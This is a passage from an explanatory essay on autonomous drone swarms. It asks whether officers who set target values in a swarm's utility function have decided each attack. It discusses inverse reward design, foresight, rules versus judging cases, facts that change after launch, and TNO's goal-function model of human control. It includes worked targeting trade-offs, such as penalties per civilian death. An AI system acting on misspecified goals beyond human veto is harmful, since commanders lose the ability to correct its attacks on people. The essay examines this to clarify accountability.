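Four plans make six pairs. With the launcher valued at 9, the function orders five pairs as the commander does but reverses the top two plans. With the launcher at 3, or any value between 2.5 and 4, it orders all six pairs as the commander does. The commander has corrected the launcher's value without having to name a number.

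*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of this kind, which compares a person's preferences among outcomes with those that a reward function implies. The paper warns that the measure can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from adjusting reward functions by hand to learning them. Köbis and colleagues' check is also somewhat encouraging, because people could usually tell from a few examples what a machine would do. Those examples followed very simple patterns, though, and a swarm's behaviour may be more complex.

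Under all three remedies, the swarm can still meet scenes that nobody examined before launch. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that software treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the scenes the designer had in mind. In a new scene, the software should consider other functions that fit the same evidence and act cautiously where they disagree. Suppose the commander approved the plan with all three targets present, and the radar then drives away. Some of the truck values that fit that approval now justify attacking the truck and others do not, so cautious software would send the fourth drone to the launcher instead. If the commander did value the truck at 1, this caution lowers the mission's score by a quarter of a point.

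## The argument that choosing the functions decides the attacks

Suppose the commander approved a value of 1 for the truck, the radar drove away, and a drone then killed the truck's driver. The commander never ordered that attack in words. Someone who thinks the commander decided on it anyway can argue as follows:

1. A person can decide on an attack by describing its target, without picking out the object.
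2. The encoded orders, given what the drones sense, fix what the drones attack.
3. Whoever chose the orders could foresee the kinds of attack they would produce.
4. The facts behind that choice still hold when the drones use force.

Therefore, the person who chose the encoded orders decided on each attack.

If the argument is right, a swarm that has lost its link needs no further human decisions, because people made them all before launch. In *Out of the Loop*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) come close to this view. They accept that software will not soon be able to make some judgements the law of war requires, such as how much civilian harm is excessive. But they think people make those judgements when they program the weapon and, above all, when a commander orders it into battle, so they find the label "human out of the loop" misleading.

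American diplomats made a similar argument in Geneva. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) says that a munition that steers itself to a programmed target carries out the intentions of the forces that fired it, and that this "does not amount to a delegation of decision-making from humans to machines".

But the American papers do not reach the argument's conclusion. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that commanders may lawfully use a weapon against targets they did not know of when activating it. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) adds that the weapon must reliably direct force at military objectives, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive, and the commander must take feasible precautions.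 On this view, commanders answer for the decision to use the weapon, and the law does not require a separate decision about each object. In 2024, the United States again told the UN that existing law provides the rules for such weapons. This position could hold even if the four-step argument fails.

### Deciding by description

Commanders have long decided on attacks by describing the targets rather than picking each one. A commander who shells an enemy headquarters compound does not choose which soldiers the shells will hit, and the American paper of 2018 compares this to confining an autonomous weapon to such a compound. The paper also mentions a radar-seeking missile, HARM, and an artillery shell, SMArt 155, which senses programmed categories of target and guides itself to them. The 2019 paper adds a commander who lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass because enemy tanks may come that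 way. In each case, it seems natural to say that the commander decided on the attack. Anyone who denies this has to accept that nobody decided to destroy the tank that hits the mine, which would make it too easy for the person who laid the mine to escape responsibility.

A swarm's target values are harder to fit into this pattern because a swarm, unlike a mine, compares targets. A critic can say that the commander specified only how much targets are worth relative to each other, without describing any target.

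In a small enough case, though, that rate of exchange can be written as a description. In the running example, with values of 10, 9 and 1, the swarm treats the truck as if it were following this order: "Attack the truck if the radar and the launcher have both gone, or if one of them has gone and all four drones are still flying." A commander can read that order and approve or reject it, and one who approves it has decided by description just as much as one who lays mines.

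This reply succeeds only if somebody works out the sentence. With 20 vehicles of different values, the equivalent order might run to thousands of clauses, and nobody would read it. It would still be a description in the mathematical sense, but a person can hardly decide using a description that nobody has seen. The premise therefore holds for artillery, mines and radar-seeking missiles, and for trade-offs simple enough to put into words. For larger trade-offs, whether it holds depends on how much the commander could foresee.

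Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and this also affects the premise. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), treats activation as the start of the attack. From that moment, anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger, even if no sensor has yet detected it. Answering a similar question in 2019, the United States said that activating a weapon might not be an attack.

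The view of Boulanin and colleagues, who want strict limits on these weapons, supports the argument more than the American view does. Under their view, though, the commander decided on one wide attack rather than an attack on the truck. If the attack begins only when a drone turns towards the truck, the commander may already be out of contact.

### What else shapes the result

The attack depends on which drones can exchange messages, as well as on the encoded orders and the drones' sensor readings. With values of 10, 9 and 8, the swarm attacks the truck when all four drones are in contact, and also when one drone loses contact with the other three. As an earlier example showed, it does not attack the truck when it splits into two pairs. The orders, vehicles and camera images are the same in all three cases. Only the broken links differ, and those may depend on a hill or a jammer.

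A defender of the argument can repair the premise by adding messages, delays and lost drones to the list of inputs. Given all of them, software without random steps will always produce the same allocation. But this does little to show that the person who chose the values decided the attacks, because many other people also shaped those inputs. In the case at the start of this section, the radar's crew caused the attack on the truck as surely as the officer who set its value, since no drone would have gone there if the crew had stayed. The crew did not decide to kill the driver, so causing an attack is not the same as deciding on it.

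Unlike the radar's crew, the officer set the value in order to influence which targets the drones would attack, and the army gave the officer that task. No other person intervenes between the officer's choice and the explosion, and machines, as the United States put it in 2018, are not "intervening moral agents". This is a good reply for attacks that go as planned. It explains why the people who set the values are responsible and cannot pass that responsibility to the software.

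The argument works less well for mistakes. A drone that takes an ambulance for a launcher has not followed its order to attack launchers. The American paper itself counts accidental attacks that kill civilians as "unintended engagements". In the earlier example with 50 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, 29 per cent of the objects the software labelled as launchers were something else. Whoever approved that threshold knowing this figure decided to run a serious risk of wrong attacks, but did not decide to attack this particular ambulance.

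Software faults have the same effect. The wrong software load sent two Golden Horde bombs to a fail-safe location, though the planner who ranked the targets had not decided that they should land there. Someone had chosen the location as a fallback, but probably not with this fault in mind. The conclusion can therefore cover, at most, the attacks in which the drones identified the object correctly and the software worked as its users understood it, not "each attack".

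### The truck at 8 instead of 1

Foresight is easiest to test on a single number. The commander ranked the truck third, and a staff officer has to choose a value for it. With the radar at 10 and the launcher at 9, these are the consequences of two possible choices:

| Value of the truck | When the swarm attacks it | Share of the 16 scenes with a truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both other targets have gone, or one has gone and all four drones are flying | 6 of 16 |
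| 8 | Both have gone, or one has gone and at least two drones are flying, or all targets are present and at least three drones are flying | 12 of 16 |

At a value of 8, the swarm attacks the truck in the most ordinary scene, with every target in place and every drone in the air. One simulation before launch would show this, so the officer could foresee the attack, and the premise is true.

However, being able to foresee an attack is a low standard for having decided on it. Three officers might each enter 8 for different reasons. The first wants to destroy the truck because it carries the launcher's missiles. The second knows that a drone will go there and does not mind. The third types 10, 9 and 8 only to show the order of priority and never runs the simulation. The drones fly the same way in all three cases, but only the first officer clearly decided to attack the truck. The second accepted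 the attack as a consequence, which many people would also count as deciding. The third was careless. Criminal lawyers similarly distinguish intention, recklessness and negligence, and they do not treat a negligent person as having chosen the result.

The premise about foresight is therefore too weak to support the conclusion. It would have to require that the person actually foresaw the kinds of attack and accepted them. A defender of the argument can agree and demand this of commanders. Schmitt and Thurnher make a similar demand, writing that a commander who launches such a weapon must understand its range, its blast radius and "the subjective values embedded in it", and ideally should be able to raise or lower those values. By that standard, a commander who does not know whether the truck's value is 1 or 8 should not launch. Their position is more demanding than the slogan that humans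 always decide, and it would not allow a commander to approve a table of numbers without understanding their effects.

The test also raises the question of who made the decision. The commander wrote "truck third", which fits both values. If the officer chose 8 and the commander never saw the number, the argument implies that the officer made the decision and may have had no authority to put the driver under attack. The commander can adopt the choice by reviewing it, but signing without a review would not make the attack the commander's decision.

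At a value of 1, the attack is harder to foresee but not impossible. Suppose the radar and the launcher each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving before the swarm arrives, independently, while the truck stays and all four drones survive. The swarm then attacks the truck whenever at least one of the other two has gone, with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

A commander accepts the attack by launching after hearing this figure, but not by launching after seeing only the expected plan, in which no drone goes near the truck.

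Such figures are difficult to calculate for larger missions. Boulanin and colleagues point out that even software that follows fixed if-then rules can be hard to predict, because the consequences depend on an environment that nobody knows fully in advance. The previous section's experiments also suggest that people often misjudge what a function of only four numbers will do. A staff can still foresee the consequences, but it has to run simulations to do so.

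### Facts that change after launch

Even a decision made with perfect foresight depends on facts that can change. In an example from the American paper of 2018, an attack on an authorised target may count as unintended if the two sides agree to a ceasefire after the authorisation. The commander can call the drones back while the link holds, but if it is lost, they will attack under an authorisation that the commander would withdraw.

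The values can also lose their justification. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine programming a weapon to accept a certain number of civilian deaths for destroying a tank. They think one death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. They also observe that destroying a command post matters more early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. If the enemy's army collapsed, a swarm launched during the battle might still be using the first day's values, which might no longer be justified even though the tanks were the same.

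At that point, the commander can't be reached to cancel the attack, and an enemy soldier's surrender helps only if the drones recognise it. The drones can stop themselves if somebody loaded a condition for stopping, such as a time limit or a crowd near the target, but their cameras can't detect a ceasefire. Any such condition is also one more encoded order, and it covers only the changes its author expected.

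Boulanin and colleagues sort human choices about a target into four types. A person may pick every target, choose from a list the software offers, approve the software's choice, or only have the power to veto it. A swarm without a communications link does not allow even a veto. The disarmament organisation Article 36 (2016) includes timely human judgement and the potential for timely intervention among its key elements of human control, but adds that listing these elements does not settle how much control is enough.

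Defenders can answer that soldiers have always used weapons they could not recall. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and Schmitt and Thurnher mention an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which may fly for hours. But a shell lands within minutes, and a cruise missile normally flies to a target that a person picked. A swarm may both attack hours after launch, as a cruise missile can, and select among targets itself.

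Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the longer it has been since a human last adjusted the weapon, the greater the risk of unexpected results and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. They also say that commanders who expect jamming should recognise that launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement. On their account, a commander who ignores this has still made a decision, though a poor one. The problem is more serious for the four-step argument, because a decision based on facts that are no longer true does not clearly extend to the attack that follows.

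The commander can do something about this by setting limits. Suppose the decision to launch relies on three facts: there is no ceasefire, no civilians are near the targets, and the vehicles are still in military use. If these facts change independently, at average rates of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.02 times an hour, the chance that all three still hold after $t$ hours is

$$e^{-(0.005 + 0.05 + 0.02)\,t} = e^{-0.075t}$$

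The probability that a decision made at launch is still good falls to 47 per cent after ten hours. To keep this probability at 95 per cent or higher, the commander's permission to attack must expire after about 41 minutes. If the commander instead sends the swarm to an area that civilians cannot enter, the rate at which civilians arrive no longer matters, and the limit rises to about two hours. How long the decision remains good depends mostly on the fact that changes fastest.

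That is roughly the position of Boulanin and colleagues, whose approach depends on combining limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision. They accept that a user may reasonably rely on assumptions made at activation if the targets are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and will remain so. They conclude that human supervision seems necessary in "all but the most static and predictable" environments. A swarm cut off from supervision by jamming would therefore have to stay within those static and predictable environments.

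The ICRC holds that control during a weapon's development cannot be enough by itself, because battlefields vary too much. Values set for one valley on the morning of the launch address this problem better than factory settings, because the person setting them knows the time and place. Boulanin and colleagues would still want the person using the weapon to make judgements about the specific attack, since they warn that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

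### Writing a rule and judging a case

Another objection applies even if no facts change. Judging a case differs from writing a rule for cases like it, and someone who has only written the rule may not have decided the case.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule covers cases that share a few features, because applying it to such cases usually serves its purpose. A restaurant, for example, bans dogs because they often disturb customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it doesn't keep out a customer who shouts. Any rule with real force produces such errors, since a rule that people could ignore whenever it failed to serve its purpose would only be advice.

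Suppose a commander permits attacks on covered military trucks on a supply road after dark. Of 100 such trucks, 95 carry ammunition and 5 carry refugees. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers those five, and under-inclusive because it misses a civilian bus full of shells. The commander may know the proportions and think the rule justified, but would not order an attack on one of the five trucks after seeing the children in the back. It is odd to say that someone decided on an attack by writing a rule if they would reject that attack on seeing the facts.

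A utility function can reduce these errors by weighing more features, such as the truck's speed, escort and direction, but it cannot remove them, because it gives no weight to features that nobody listed. The commander who looks into the truck can respond to those features.

Several critics of autonomous weapons build on this difference. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that applying the law of war takes interpretation, much as a trial does, and that people have a duty not to give an automated process the authority to kill. Boulanin and colleagues write that a person can show restraint or mercy when the law would permit an attack, but a weapon strikes whenever the sensor data match the target description. Programming it to recognise a white flag would not restore the human ability to adapt to the circumstances.

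Schmitt and Thurnher reply that human judgement is often worse than its defenders suppose. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew close past two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* believed that an Iranian airliner was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Emotions can also lead people to commit massacres, not only to show mercy. Schauer, too, saw rules as a way to restrain people who would judge badly. If soldiers watching the supply road would wrongly attack 10 trucks in every 100, a rule that would lead to 5 wrongful attacks is safer. That is a strong argument for using the rule, but it does not show that the rule's author decided each case, because a rule can cause fewer wrongful deaths than human judgement would and still be applied without anyone judging the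 case.

The better reply is that commanders already bind their subordinates by general orders, and armed forces could not function without them. An admiral who orders captains to sink any enemy warship in certain waters has decided that those ships should be sunk, and people don't object that the admiral did not see each one.

But a captain has to carry out the admiral's order. If the captain finds a warship burning and its crew taking to the lifeboats, he or she can hold fire, and as Schmitt and Thurnher note, a subordinate must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. The admiral's order covers the usual case and the captain judges whether this is one, but a swarm without a communications link has no one to make that judgment.

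In practice, the second person may do little. The lawyer Merel Ekelhof has described how a pilot may release a guided bomb on coordinates that others chose, relying on their assessment of the target's status and the expected civilian harm. She argues for looking at control across the whole targeting process, not only at the person who releases the weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, based on a symbol on a screen. If such people barely judge the case, whoever set the criteria has in effect made the decision.

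Both sides agree that a cursory final approval counts for little. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise real control. The United States said in 2018 that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". Boulanin and colleagues add that a system with such an operator may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

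The American diplomats conclude from this that judgement matters more than manual control, and that automation can give people more time to exercise it. Critics conclude that a pilot or missile crew without time to think is a problem to correct, not a precedent for removing the person. The critics have the stronger argument here, because a bad practice does not justify going further in the same direction. But their standard, taken strictly, requires a person to reason about every use of force. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that this would exclude nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those used against unoccupied military objects such as missiles and drones. The standard might also rule out much ordinary artillery fire.

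### Goal functions as a form of human control

Some researchers see encoded values as the proper way to exercise human control. Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO proposed this in 2019 in the military journal *Militaire Spectator*. Like Schauer, they start from the weakness of rules. Rules of engagement loaded into a machine are easy to read, and people can usually tell when the machine breaks one. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and conflicting rules have to be weighed against each other.

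They would therefore give the machine an explicit goal function (another name for a utility function) and divide the work of writing it. The legislature would write the ethical and legal part, which would apply to military operations in general. For each mission, the government and military authorities would add strategic goals and rules of engagement. The commander would then write a mission goal function within those limits, and courts would judge any violations. The software could work out how to reach the goals but never change them. The ethical part could be public so that campaigners, allies and judges could inspect it.

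Elands and colleagues also want the commander to test the function before the mission by asking what the machine would do in hypothetical scenarios. The machine would explain its chosen plan, and the commander could approve or veto it and could still abort the mission later. Some rules could stay hard-coded as "red lines", even if this sometimes lowers the plan's utility, because they would make the machine easier to understand and trust.

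This is the best version of the view that choosing a function can be a human decision. It requires the foresight that the four-step argument only assumes, and it moves hard choices from a tired officer to people who have time and authority. Elands and colleagues also make the fair point that control is already divided among so many people, including the engineers who decide what collateral-damage software treats as noise, that it can be hard to say who is responsible for the outcome.

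The division of work has a weakness, because the penalty for deaths and the target values have to share a scale. With the penalty of 10 points per death used earlier, the software accepts up to 0.54 expected deaths to attack a launcher worth 9. If the legislature fixes that penalty but the commander values the launcher at 90, the limit rises to 5.4. To keep control of the trade-off, the legislature would also have to limit the target values, and so decide roughly what a launcher is worth before the war begins.

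The function also leaves important choices to engineers. Elands and colleagues mention that software can judge an uncertain plan by its average result or by its worst. Suppose a strike on the launcher gains 5.4 points on average and has a 1 per cent chance of killing one civilian, with a penalty of 10 for the death. The average score is then 5.3, so software that uses the average attacks. In the worst case, the drone misses the launcher and kills the civilian, for a score of −10, so software that avoids the worst result holds its fire, even though its goal function is the same. TNO's *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023) adds that the machine needs a world model, a representation of its surroundings that lets it predict the effects of its actions. An error in that model can change the attack without any change in the goals.

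The proposal aims to make the machine choose what qualified people would choose with enough time and information. That is a sensible standard for the quality of its choices, but matching a person's decision is different from carrying one out. If an aide always guesses correctly what a general would order, the guesses are still not the general's orders. The general can adopt them in advance by telling the aide to act on them, but that brings back the questions about foresight and changing facts.

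Elands and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method would relieve commanders of much of the moral burden, but a critic could take this as evidence that the commander decides less. The researchers also propose that anyone who overrides a plan derived from the function should be held responsible for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to justify the override in court. This would deter reckless overrides, but it could also discourage a careful officer from stopping an attack that looks wrong.

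The researchers say their claims still need scientific validation, and planned experiments on how people make such trade-offs. Their scheme also relies on contact with the machine. If jamming cuts the link, the tests before launch and the red lines remain, but nobody can abort the mission. The commander could have vetoed the plan the drones showed before take-off, but cannot veto the new one they make after the radar drives away.
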